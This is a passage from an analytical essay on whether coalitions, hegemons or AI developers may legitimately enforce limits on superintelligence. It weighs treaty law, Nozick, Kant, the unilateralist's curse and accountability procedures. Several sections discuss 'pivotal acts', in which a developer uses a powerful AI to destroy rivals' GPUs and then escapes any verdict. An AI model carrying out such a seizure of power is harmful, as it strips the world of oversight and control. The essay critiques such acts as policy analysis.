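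Consent is a weaker justification for force against a former party. Withdrawal normally ends a state's duty to follow a treaty, though the treaty can provide otherwise. The MIRI draft reclassifies a state that leaves as a non-party and allows the same measures against it as against any other non-party, so it doesn't rely on the state's earlier consent. One could still argue that the state accepted this condition when it joined, much as an employee might agree not to work for a competitor after leaving, but the promise might be decades old and the government that made it long gone.

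Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, imposed after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had already withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But North Korea was still a UN member and had accepted the Council's authority by joining. The case shows that leaving one agreement doesn't release a state from another, but not that former treaty partners keep a right to use force.

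A state that never joined the coalition made no promise to observe the limit and had no say in where it was set. If the coalition destroys that state's hardware, the state is in much the same position as the victim of a unilateral act. An agreement between two countries to bomb a third gives the third no more say than if one of them had decided alone.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it might not be able to join an agreement in the usual way because Beijing claims it as part of China and few governments recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow its own nuclear precedent. Although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts international inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar declaration about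 AI would be real consent, but it would commit Taiwan to rules that it could not help change, although Beijing could.

### Treaty law and the ban on force

Under the Vienna Convention's general rule, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent. The state must accept a duty expressly and in writing, but the Convention presumes consent to a right unless the state indicates otherwise.

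The MIRI draft doesn't fit this rule well. It allows Protective Actions against a non-party that is developing superintelligence "in violation of" the articles on training, chips and research, but those articles create duties only for parties. A non-party that trains a system ten times over the limit therefore doesn't violate them. Similarly, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it by acquiring nuclear weapons.

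Export controls are easier to justify than strikes. States can generally choose what to sell and to whom, subject to their trade agreements, so a coalition doesn't need an outsider's consent to refuse it chips. But the draft's rule that only parties may own powerful AI chips goes further. If an outsider already has such chips or can make them, the coalition is claiming authority over property on that state's own soil.

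A treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty, if states generally follow the rule and regard it as law. If nearly every country banned superintelligence for many years, the ban might become customary law, although a state that had consistently objected from the start could usually claim an exemption. But even a customary ban would only make an outsider's project illegal, and most violations of international law don't give other states a right to attack the violator.

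The United Nations Charter is the main law on the use of force between states. It bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. The two main exceptions are self-defense and action authorized by the Security Council.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on this article and adds that the scale and speed of the threat from superintelligence may require striking first. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may ever strike first. *Charter of the United Nations 1945*, a chapter in a book on the right of self-defense, concludes from the drafting records that states meant to keep the Charter from weakening the right they already had. Those who think this older right includes striking first often use a standard from the *Caroline* affair, a dispute over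 a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Under that standard, the need for defense must be immediate and overwhelming, with no alternative and no time to deliberate.

Most AI projects would not meet that standard. The builders might hope to cure cancer, and the disaster would come from losing control of the system, which is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. The disaster might also be years away. The draft's low training limit is a sensible precaution, but it is hard to present as a response to an imminent attack.

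Governments might come to accept a wider reading of self-defense if they believed that everyone's survival was at stake. But every state could then use that reading, including one that claimed that a rival's virus laboratory threatened humanity.

Security Council authorization would be a much firmer basis. The Council can find that a project threatens peace, order sanctions and, if those are inadequate, authorize force. UN members have agreed that it acts on their behalf and that they will carry out its decisions. Since nearly every country is a member, almost any state that refused an AI agreement would already have accepted the authority of a body that could order it to stop. The Charter also entitles a state to take part, without a vote, in the Council's discussion of a dispute to which it is a party. The MIRI draft gives a state that hasn't joined no such right before a strike.

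Authorizing force takes nine of the UN Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. An agreement between the United States and China would not be enough, because Russia, France or Britain could veto the authorization. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on force. Any of the five permanent members could therefore build superintelligence and veto the use of force against itself.

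The MIRI draft doesn't require the Council's approval for a strike. Scher and colleagues cite the Council's power to take military measures as precedent for states protecting their own security. That precedent seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the Charter gives the power to the Council and not to individual states. The Charter also forbids regional organizations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorization. The MIRI coalition would not be regional, but the rule shows that states don't acquire the Council's authority just by forming a group.

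Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it was obtained by threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. If a country joins the coalition only because its data centers would otherwise be bombed, its consent is therefore valid only if the threat was lawful.

The governments that negotiated the Convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. A poor country that joins to keep its supply of chips would probably be bound, even if it had no realistic alternative.

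The website draft admits that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". One reader of the later version called the idea that signatories could regulate non-signatories "absolutely wild politically", and asked why a superpower would permanently give up so much power. A co-author replied that the agreement assumes leaders are already very worried about superintelligence, and that refusing to join would then have little appeal. That may explain why outsiders would give in, but not what would give the coalition the right to force them.

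### Self-defense as a moral argument

There may be a moral case for a strike even if current law doesn't permit one, just as no one needs a drunk driver's permission to take away the keys. A government that builds superintelligence puts about eight billion people at risk without asking them, so it has weak grounds to complain that the coalition acted without its consent. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical announcement by the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives and defend themselves.

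If the danger is as great as they believe, self-defense is a strong argument for using force against a state that never agreed. But it supports force by a single actor just as well. A person under threat doesn't need the neighbors' approval to defend themselves, and the MIRI draft likewise lets any one party strike. A state outside the coalition could claim the same right, and in principle so could a company.

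Self-defense would not justify every pivotal act, though. Defensive force should target the source of the danger, which rules out destroying every GPU. A developer that built an extremely powerful AI to stop its rivals would also be imposing on everyone the kind of risk it claimed to be preventing. These objections concern the target and the method, not how many people decide, so a single state could avoid both by carefully disabling one dangerous data center. A coalition that destroyed every GPU would still face at least the first objection.

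The argument also depends on whose estimate of the danger counts. If the coalition puts the chance of extinction at one in ten and the outsider puts it at one in a million, each can sincerely believe it is the victim. Agreement among rivals such as the United States and China would be some evidence that the coalition's fear was not a pretext, but it would not amount to the outsider's consent.

### Nozick and compensation for outsiders

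The philosopher Robert Nozick considered a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined people without a government who pay private associations to protect their rights. One association becomes dominant in an area, but a few independents refuse to join and insist on punishing wrongdoers themselves. The independents' methods may be unreliable, so the association's clients risk being punished for things they didn't do.

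Nozick argued that the association may forbid the independents to use risky methods against its clients, even though they never agreed to its rules. In return, it must compensate them for the disadvantage, most simply by protecting them in disputes with its clients. Nozick thought a minimal state could arise this way without violating anyone's rights.

The coalition resembles Nozick's dominant association, and the states outside it resemble his independents. The comparison is stronger in one respect, because the independents could still use their own methods on each other, whereas a state can't build superintelligence in a way that endangers only other outsiders.

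Whether the coalition would owe outsiders compensation depends on what it forbids. Nozick thought that someone with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive should be compensated, because driving is an ordinary activity that most people rely on. He did not think society owed anything to someone it stopped from playing Russian roulette on unwilling strangers. Anyone who accepts the MIRI view of superintelligence would compare building it to the roulette. On that view, the coalition would owe an outsider nothing for the lost chance to build superintelligence, but would owe something for restricting ordinary uses of AI.

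Suppose an outsider could earn $10 billion a year by running existing AI systems on its own chips, but only $7 billion by renting monitored chips from the coalition. It also hopes to earn trillions from superintelligence. Under Nozick's principle, the coalition could ignore the trillions but might owe up to $3 billion a year for the lost income from existing systems. The amount could be lower, because he required compensation only for real disadvantages compared with a normal situation, not for every lost dollar. In his view, the coalition would owe this compensation for forcibly preventing the outsider from building or using its own chips, not merely for declining to trade.

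The benefits in the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal don't pass this test very well, because they are rewards for joining. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and wealthier members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. Countries that stay out would face bans on their AI services, restrictions on raw materials for AI hardware, and the loss of chips.

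For Nozick, independents are still owed compensation if they refuse to join. The coalition could come closer to his standard by offering the same access to any state that let inspectors confirm it was staying below the limits, whether or not it signed the agreement. It could also pay for the inspections, since the Technical Governance Team expects monitoring costs to burden small economies most. Plan A promises data centers and a share of the wealth to countries that follow the rules, which is closer to compensation, although those countries would have little say in the amount.

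A single actor could meet the same standard. Nozick thought that everyone has the right to stop unreliable enforcement, and that the dominant association is the one strong enough to exercise it. If the United States enforced a limit alone and compensated everyone it restricted, his argument would support it at least as well as it would support a coalition that compensated no one. A developer that burned every GPU would need to compensate most of the world to meet the standard.

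Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's argument fails at every step. Anarchists commonly object that the independents have the same right to judge disputes as the association's clients do, so strength alone can't give the association's judgment priority. An outsider could make the same objection to giving the coalition's estimate of the danger from AI priority over its own.

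### Kant and the duty to accept a common law

Immanuel Kant's political philosophy offers a better reason to distinguish a coalition from a single actor. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that people who can't avoid affecting each other have a duty to leave the state of nature, a condition without common laws or judges, and that they may force others to leave it with them. He reasoned that even well-meaning people disagree about their rights, and without a common judge each will do what seems right to them, so nobody is secure.

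That describes the dispute over superintelligence quite well. Two governments could look at the same evidence in good faith and disagree about whether a training run was safe. Neither has an obvious right to impose its answer on the other, but a catastrophe would not stay on one side of the border, so they can't both have their way. On this view, a state that refuses to accept any common rule about AI wrongs everyone else, even before any project has done harm.

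Kant applied the argument somewhat differently to states. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he wrote that states also ought to leave their lawless condition, but that others may not force them into a larger political union, because they already have their own legal systems. He proposed a voluntary league instead. By that standard, a coalition could invite an outsider to join but not compel it. One could revise Kant's position by arguing that his reason for exempting states is weaker for superintelligence, since even excellent courts at home don't protect foreigners from what a country's laboratories might release.

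Even the revised argument would not allow one state or company to impose its own rule. Kant thought that one person's will can't make law for others who are equally free, and that only a will they all share can. A hegemon could therefore stop a dangerous project without having authority to legislate for the world.

Two states acting together have the same difficulty, because their agreement includes only two wills. A rule that Washington and Beijing made for everyone would still be imposed on every other state. The earlier MIRI draft gave each member a vote, so it is much closer than the later draft to what Kant's argument requires. The argument favors a coalition over a hegemon only to the extent that the states the coalition coerces can help make its rules.

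### Chips, people and governments

A coalition would need very few countries to be powerful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a large dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The data are from early 2025 and cover only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so the exact shares are uncertain. If the dataset is representative, the US and Chinese governments control about 90 percent of the relevant hardware but represent only about 21 percent of the world's people.

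The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. Adding China raises the share of people whose governments have agreed to 21 percent. This is a real difference from unilateral action, but it leaves out most of the world. Adding India would raise the share to about 39 percent but add little computing power. A coalition that chose its members for their chips would have no strong reason to give India a vote, but a coalition that cared about consent would want India early.

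States also have sources of power other than control of existing chips. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage, and expects them to bargain over security guarantees, exemptions and access to technology. Some of them make equipment or components that the coalition would need to control, so they could demand a say in the rules. A country with a large population and no chip industry would have much less to bargain with.

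Even a coalition of nearly every country, however large its share of the world's population, can't consent on behalf of a minority that never agreed to majority rule. North Korea has about 0.3 percent of the world's people, but agreement from everyone else would not be North Korea's agreement. Near-universal support might be a good reason to trust the rule, and it could help make the ban customary law, but neither is the same as consent from the state that refuses.

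In all of these figures, a government's agreement also counts as the agreement of everyone it governs. Similarly, the UN Charter opens with "We the peoples", but its preamble ends by recording that "our respective Governments" have agreed. Under the Vienna Convention, a state consents when an authorized representative signs or ratifies a treaty, or accepts it in some other agreed way, whether or not the government was elected. A state can't escape a treaty by showing that its government broke domestic law in joining, unless the violation was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

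China's government does not face competitive national elections, so its signature on a treaty would be weak evidence of what 1.4 billion people want. American voters have somewhat more control. As Friedman notes, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. But presidents make many international agreements without going to the Senate, and one who expected to lose the vote might try to do the same with an AI agreement.

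In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues quote the statement as a motivation for their agreement, but their list of possible conditions for lifting the restrictions doesn't include public support, and their draft doesn't require a popular vote before imposing them. Building superintelligence should arguably require more public support than banning it, because a ban can be reversed, unlike extinction. But a ban that delayed medical discoveries would also have victims, and they would have no more say in it than the people of a country that refused to join.

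Some people in that country might want the ban. Their government might have ignored them when it built superintelligence, and the coalition would not have asked them before attacking. The technicians and neighbors killed in a strike could include people who had opposed the project.

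## Shared decisions, error and accountability

Those deaths would be even harder to defend if the coalition had misread the evidence and the data center had been used only for weather forecasting. Even if a coalition and a single state used the same missiles, they could differ in how often they hit the wrong building and in what consequences they face when they do.

### Why one mistaken actor is enough

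Mistakes are especially likely when many actors can each decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. In a real case, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting in 1859. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

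The people in these examples don't have to be selfish, or even inclined toward action. If their estimates of a plan's value scatter around the true value, the highest estimate will usually be too high, and whoever holds it is the one who acts. This is the unilateralist's curse. If *N* actors each independently have a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful plan, the chance that at least one carries it out is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which rises with every additional actor.

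Suppose five states could each destroy a suspicious data center. If the project is harmless, each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that a strike is right. If the project is dangerous, each has a 90 percent chance of recognizing it. The states make their mistakes independently, and the outcome depends heavily on who has to agree:

| Who decides | Chance of striking a harmless project | Chance of striking a dangerous project |
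|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 99.999% |
| One designated state | 10% | 90% |
| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five together | 0.001% | 59% |

A coalition is not automatically safer than a single dominant state. If each member may strike alone, the coalition will hit harmless projects about four times as often as a state that reserves the decision for itself. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would lift the unilateralist's curse. The tallest person could still be wrong, but the group would no longer act on its most extreme opinion.

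Unanimity almost eliminates wrongful strikes, but it also lets 41 percent of the dangerous projects continue. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one mistaken member can block a good plan. They give UN Security Council vetoes as an example, but accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest disagreement.

Majority voting does well at both catching dangerous projects and sparing harmless ones, but someone who fears extinction might still want any state to be able to act alone. If false alarms and real dangers are equally common, letting any state act is better than majority voting only when missing a dangerous project is more than about 47 times as bad as striking a harmless one. With ten false alarms for every real danger, the threshold is about 470 times.

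Those conditions are easy to meet if a wrongful strike kills a hundred technicians and a missed project kills eight billion people, but harder if the target has nuclear weapons. If a wrongful strike led to a war that killed 80 million people, missing a dangerous project would be 100 times as bad, and majority voting would be better once false alarms were more than about twice as common as real dangers. Not every missed project would end in extinction, and states that vote against a strike can keep watching and vote again. The argument for letting one state act alone is strongest when the target is weak and time is very short.

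### When everyone has read the same report

The benefits of voting depend on the states making different mistakes. If all five rely on one intelligence report, and the report wrongly describes a harmless project as dangerous 10 percent of the time, they will wrongly strike 10 percent of the time under any of the rules. If only half of each state's errors come from the shared report, majority voting still can't reduce the risk below 5 percent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that a vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Governments that trust each other's intelligence can easily make the same mistake, as several did about Iraq in 2003.

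Including rivals in the coalition would help it catch errors. Chinese and American intelligence services have different sources and an incentive to find each other's mistakes, so China's agreement with an American report would be stronger evidence that the report is right than Britain's would be. The MIRI draft's separate American and Chinese verification efforts help, but the technical body passes everything it learns to both countries, so an error in its records could still mislead them both.

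Shared interests can have the same effect as shared evidence. The United States and China might both be glad to see a third country's AI industry destroyed, and therefore too willing to believe it was dangerous. A government with less to gain, perhaps Brazil's, could add a more independent judgment even if it had few spies and no advanced chips.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss several ways to choose the voters. Including only those able to carry out a plan is simple, but it can skew the result, because actors who thought the plan was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. A vote on AI limits among the countries with the most advanced AI would leave out any government that had avoided the technology as too dangerous. It may also be fairer to include everyone the decision would affect.

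They also see a case for excluding some capable actors. If five countries vote on a project and one intends to go ahead whatever the result, that country's vote would influence the others' conduct without limiting its own. A coalition could use this argument to deny a vote to a state that refuses to be bound by its rules. The argument is a weaker reason for refusing to listen to that state, which may have evidence that nobody else has.

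### Developers face the same curse

The curse applies to building superintelligence at least as much as to preventing it. If ten companies could each build it, and each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous design was safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 65 percent. However careful nine of the companies were, they could not stop the tenth from going ahead. Companies also hope for profit and fame, which the model leaves out, so the real problem is probably worse.

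Leaving the decision to national regulators would reduce the number of decision-makers, but Bostrom and colleagues note that it would create a new unilateralist situation among countries, in which the country that views a project most favorably is the most likely to allow it. This is a strong argument for a common limit on AI. But if any state may enforce that limit with missiles, the limit replaces one unilateralist situation with another.

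A developer considering a pivotal act should also ask why nobody else has carried one out. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious such an actor should be in a simple case, where plans are as likely to be good as bad and each actor's estimate is as uncertain as the plans' values. A sole actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two independent actors, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations of the plans' values, and with four, above 1. The others' restraint is evidence against the plan, though weak evidence if they held back only because they feared prison.

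*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes the opposite view of unilateral action. It draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that a rule against acting alone might have done harm in the past, because mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse brought them closer to the right amount.

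The historical objection seems strong for leaks and unpopular theories, which other people can check and dispute afterward. The MIRI draft relies on this kind of unilateral action. It protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, offers them asylum, and cancels any contract that would keep them silent. If the report is false, the coalition wastes an inspection. A mistaken airstrike does far more damage, and a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

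### Buchanan and Keohane's proposal

A good voting rule reduces mistakes but does nothing for the victims of those that remain. It also does little to stop a government from attacking when it knows its evidence is weak. Robert Keohane and the philosopher Allen Buchanan tried to address both problems in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), which considers military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. Most strikes on AI projects would be of this kind.

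They would permit such action only under rules that hold governments accountable for their claims. A state that wants to strike first would have to make a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree in advance to let an impartial body investigate afterward. That body would compare the state's claims with what investigators find and judge whether the force was proportionate. If the claims were wrong or the force excessive, the state would face sanctions.

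States that opposed the attack can also face sanctions, which might include paying for reconstruction, if the investigation shows that the danger was real. Holding both sides accountable is meant to discourage careless vetoes as well as careless wars. If the Council blocks the action, the state that proposed it can take its case to a coalition of democracies, with similar reviews before and after any attack.

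Buchanan and Keohane anticipate two ways in which a powerful state might escape accountability. It could refuse to pay compensation, so they suggest having it deposit the money before it attacks. The 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran used a similar deposit of assets. The state could also veto the investigation's findings if it is a permanent member of the Security Council. They propose that the Council agree beforehand to treat votes on the investigation as procedural, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes.

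### Objections to the proposal

Steven Lee, in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), objects that good procedures don't explain why the target may be attacked. An attacker is liable to force, but a state that is only expected to attack may have done nothing yet. Buchanan argued in later work that a state can become liable by wrongfully imposing a terrible risk on others. That argument fits superintelligence better than most wars, since a reckless training run could endanger everyone while it was under way, even if the developers meant no harm. It doesn't settle who decides how large the risk is.

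In *Are Institutions and Empiricism Enough?*, Lister (2011) doubts that the procedures would produce good judgments. Groups don't always reason better than individuals, and a state considering war is unlikely to share everything it knows and has incentives to reach the wrong answer. Lister also stresses that even precise attacks almost always kill civilians, while the need for a preventive attack is much less certain. Buchanan suggested excluding states with recent serious human rights violations from the process, but Lister thinks that would rule out nearly every state able to use it, including the United States.

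*Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) surveys other critics. David Luban worries that any general rule permitting preventive war would permit too many such wars. Richard Tuck and Nicholas Rengger doubt that a review could restrain powerful states unless the reviewers had nearly the authority of a world government. Harold Koh thinks a state that expects a deadly attack has little reason to respond with measured force. Henry Shue is more sympathetic, because a credible review could reduce the mutual fear of surprise attack that makes states strike early.

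According to Banta, Buchanan replies that the critics assume today's incentives. Powerful states want allies and credibility, which gives them a reason to accept the rules, and weaker states want to restrain the powerful. Banta considers the debate stuck because nobody has built the institutions, so nobody can observe whether they work. He himself objects that the proposal neglects what happens after a war, especially one that overthrows a government. This objection matters less for a strike on one data center, and the MIRI draft forbids using a strike as a pretext for regime change. But the objection would apply if a strike started a larger war.

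Michael Doyle's similar proposal weighs how deadly a threat is, how likely it is, and whether force would be legitimate and legal. A high rating on one of these can make up for a low rating on another. This could go badly wrong with superintelligence, because eight billion possible deaths might outweigh almost any doubt about whether a particular project was dangerous.

### How the MIRI draft compares

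The MIRI draft provides fairly well for gathering evidence about its own parties. When one party accuses another of cheating, the Executive Council can ask the technical body to compile documents and hold closed sessions with experts. If this leads to an inspection, the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors, so neither can easily choose a biased team. Each party can face up to 20 of these inspections a year.

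But every such inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Either could then strike the other without asking the council. It seems backward to require both governments' approval for an inspection but only one's for a strike, because a mistaken inspection does little harm and could prevent a mistaken strike. The problem is smaller at declared facilities, where inspectors from both countries would already be present, but serious at suspected secret sites, where evidence is likely to be poorest.

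If two council members each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging whether a project is dangerous, letting either one order a strike means they wrongly strike 19 percent of harmless projects. Requiring both to agree reduces this to 1 percent, but they then stop only 81 percent of dangerous projects. The draft uses the first rule for strikes and the second for reviewing them, so one government can start a wrongful strike and one council member can block the finding that it was wrong. This exposes the draft to both forms of the curse.

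Buchanan and Keohane's test is whether an attacker must present its evidence, before acting, to someone who can question it. The MIRI draft doesn't require this, even outside emergencies. It also doesn't require the public statement accompanying a strike to include the evidence, so reviewers may have few specific claims to check.

The review afterward has similar gaps. A party can complain that another party misused its right to strike, but a non-party would have to persuade a party to complain on its behalf. If the council finds that a strike was wrongful, it has the same remedies as for any other violation, which don't include compensation for the victims. There is also no penalty for a council member who blocked a necessary inspection.

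The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much better in this respect. A majority of its fifteen-member council can approve an inspection or find a violation, so no state can veto a finding against itself. The council also reports its review of each strike to a conference of all the parties. But the earlier draft, like the later one, lets one state strike on its own judgment.

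Scher and colleagues are right that no agreement can stop a state that believes its security is at stake. A review can still be useful, because a government that expects outsiders to examine its evidence has a reason to examine it more carefully first.

### Plan A's missing procedure

Under Plan A, the two most powerful governments would have to settle much harder questions than whether a training run had crossed a fixed limit. The LessWrong critic of *AI 2040* objected in July 2026 that the plan includes no way to settle them except bargaining and threats between the two leaders. The critic asks whether the countries are supposed to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since their last resort is destroying each other's data centers.

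The critic also doubts that bargaining would lead to wise decisions. In the scenario, the governments pause at the right time and keep publicly released AI systems bad at AI research, but nothing in the process makes those choices likely. It is unclear whether this part of the scenario is a prediction or only a hope.

The author replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present race. The critic answered that the missing procedure could prevent governments from signing at all, because the danger of an AI takeover may seem vague to them, while giving a rival the power to cripple their economy is a definite risk. China might also worry that an unstable American president would use that power for reasons unrelated to AI.

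Bargaining with good information is probably better than racing without it. Plan A's transparency is also an advantage over the MIRI draft's closed sessions. When the Chinese company in the scenario makes its discovery, companies and nonprofits around the world notice and argue about it in public, so the presidents can hear from people who don't work for either of them. But this makes the lack of a procedure more frustrating, because good evidence would be available and nobody would have to consider it.

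One possible rule would keep a disputed training method banned until both governments approve it. With the error rates from the example of two council members, this would cut wrongful approvals from 19 percent to 1 percent. It would also delay 19 percent of the safe methods, but the governments could reconsider those after more testing. The ceiling would rise more slowly, and a government might withhold approval to win concessions on something else. Both governments would still know what was allowed during the dispute.

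### When a committee is more than an alliance of the strong

A second government's approval reduces error only if that government has judged the case for itself. If China approves an American strike in return for lower tariffs, the United States gains a partner, but nobody has checked the American evidence. Closed bargaining makes such trades easy to hide. To make its votes count as evidence, a committee could have each member's experts record their conclusions separately before the governments negotiate, and publish those conclusions later.

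A coalition can also find mistakes by hearing from the accused state, without giving it a vote. The state's engineers may be able to show that the suspicious building is a weather center. A dangerous project could use the delay to finish, but courts handle a similar problem by issuing a temporary order first and holding a full hearing soon afterward. A coalition could cut a site's power or network connections for a few days while it heard the case. If those measures failed, it would have to decide whether the remaining danger justified a strike without a hearing.

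Public reasons help only if they are specific enough to test. Investigators can test the claim "We believed that this site contained 20,000 chips and had passed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP", but not "We acted to protect humanity". This is an advantage of numerical limits, because nobody can find out after a successful strike whether the project would eventually have produced superintelligence. Even the FLOP total may be hard to confirm if the strike destroys the computer's records. Investigators could count the ruined chips, but would need surviving logs or witnesses to learn what the chips had been doing. A government that has to prove its case afterward would have a reason to copy the records first, or to seize the hardware instead of destroying it where possible.

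Penalties can separate governments that believe their evidence from those that have made it up. Suppose a state has to deposit $5 billion before a strike and loses it if investigators find the target was harmless. A government that is 90 percent sure the target is dangerous expects to lose $500 million, which it would probably accept if it thinks everyone's survival is at stake. A government that knows its case is false expects to lose the whole $5 billion, as long as the investigators do their job. A very rich country might still pay that much to destroy a competitor, so it should probably also risk something it can't easily replace, such as its own access to chips.

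Buchanan and Keohane's penalty for wrongly blocking a strike is harder to apply to AI. If a veto allowed someone to build a superintelligence that killed everyone, no one would be left to impose the penalty. It could work only after a near miss, in which the coalition later stopped the project by other means.

A hegemon could in principle accept all of these conditions, but it would then have given other countries real power over its decisions, even if it still did all the enforcing itself. Two great powers that refuse these conditions have less claim to be a fair tribunal, however many smaller states sign their agreement.

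A developer planning a secret pivotal act would find the conditions much harder to accept. It couldn't hold a hearing beforehand without warning its rivals, and it couldn't let outsiders test its evidence without revealing the plan. It might promise to submit to an investigation afterward, but by then its AI would be able to disable every competitor, and the developer could ignore the verdict.

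## Whether enforcement can be ended or undone

Even a developer that accepted the verdict might be unable to restore the previous situation. Governments can repeal what they have agreed, but a coalition's enforcement isn't always easier to reverse than a one-time pivotal act. "Reversible" can refer to an act of enforcement, the rule behind it, or the resulting distribution of power.

### Acts, rules and power

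If a unilateral act destroyed every GPU, people could replace the chips, though it might take a decade if the factories were gone too, but they couldn't bring back patients who died because a hospital's computers failed. A coalition has gentler tools that it can reverse, by lifting sanctions or returning seized chips, but it also has many more occasions to use force. If it had a 5 percent chance each year of carrying out a strike that killed someone, the chance of at least one such strike over forty years would be 87 percent. Deaths from those strikes would also be permanent, though there would probably be far fewer of them than from the sudden loss of every GPU.

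Limits on AI may be easier to undo after a one-time pivotal act than under a treaty. If a developer burned every GPU and then did nothing more, no rule would remain, and the effect would fade as factories made new chips. A treaty with no end date continues until somebody ends it. The exception is a pivotal act that keeps operating. If it left behind machines that destroyed new GPUs as they appeared, no government could amend the rule those machines enforced.

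The earlier distribution of power is the hardest thing to restore, because those who hold power would have to give it up. A developer that had destroyed the world's GPUs would still control the AI that did it. Shutting that AI down might return power to roughly its earlier distribution, but nobody could force the developer to do this. A coalition's power is more divided from the start, but the coalition builds things that are meant to last, such as registers of chips, remote switches and lists of researchers.

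Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralized AI infrastructure and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian ends. They reply that a race to superintelligence is worse, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer their agreement to a race, but it doesn't explain how anyone would dismantle the agreement's enforcement system afterward.

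### Changing the MIRI draft's limits

Either member of the MIRI draft's Executive Council can veto a new training limit, so the existing one stays in place for as long as Washington or Beijing wants it. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But it also makes the coalition's limit harder to lift than a hegemon's. If each government independently had an even chance of being willing to raise the limit in a given decade, the chance that both were willing would be one in four.

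The head of the technical body can make emergency changes immediately. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes these changes as effective for 30 days unless the council objects, but under the draft itself they also lapse after that unless the council approves them. This is a useful protection, because an emergency measure ends if the council does nothing. However, Article III doesn't stop the head from making the same change again on day 31. Either council member could veto it, but no other country could.

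The earlier draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has the same 30-day limit. If its fifteen-member council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority can keep the change. Majority voting makes that draft's training limits easier both to tighten and to relax.

The later agreement has no end date. A conference of the parties would review how it was working every three years but could not repeal it. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. These conditions appear in their discussion of the agreement but not in its article on duration, so a country that thought the world had met them could not use that article to demand an end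 to the restrictions.

The conditions may also be hard to meet while the ban lasts. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, which the ban is meant to prevent AI from reaching. Aligning weaker systems would therefore leave doubt about stronger ones, and a cautious government could always ask for another ten years. That might be wise, but people living under the ban would struggle to tell whether it was temporary.

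### Whether a country could really leave

An agreement with no end date can still end if a party withdraws. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most of their medium-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

The MIRI draft lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must help the coalition certify that the withdrawing party will be unable to build dangerous AI afterward. It must also send its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places under council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in past treaties. After withdrawing,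 the party can still face Protective Actions if it works toward superintelligence.

The draft doesn't authorize an attack on a country merely for leaving. A country that left and stayed away from superintelligence would no longer have to accept the council's inspections or amendments. The ban would still apply to it, however, so leaving would do little for a state that objects to the ban itself. Similarly, a doctor who resigns from a medical association can still go to prison for poisoning a patient. But the doctor remains under the country's law, while the departing state may deny that the ban has any authority over nonmembers.

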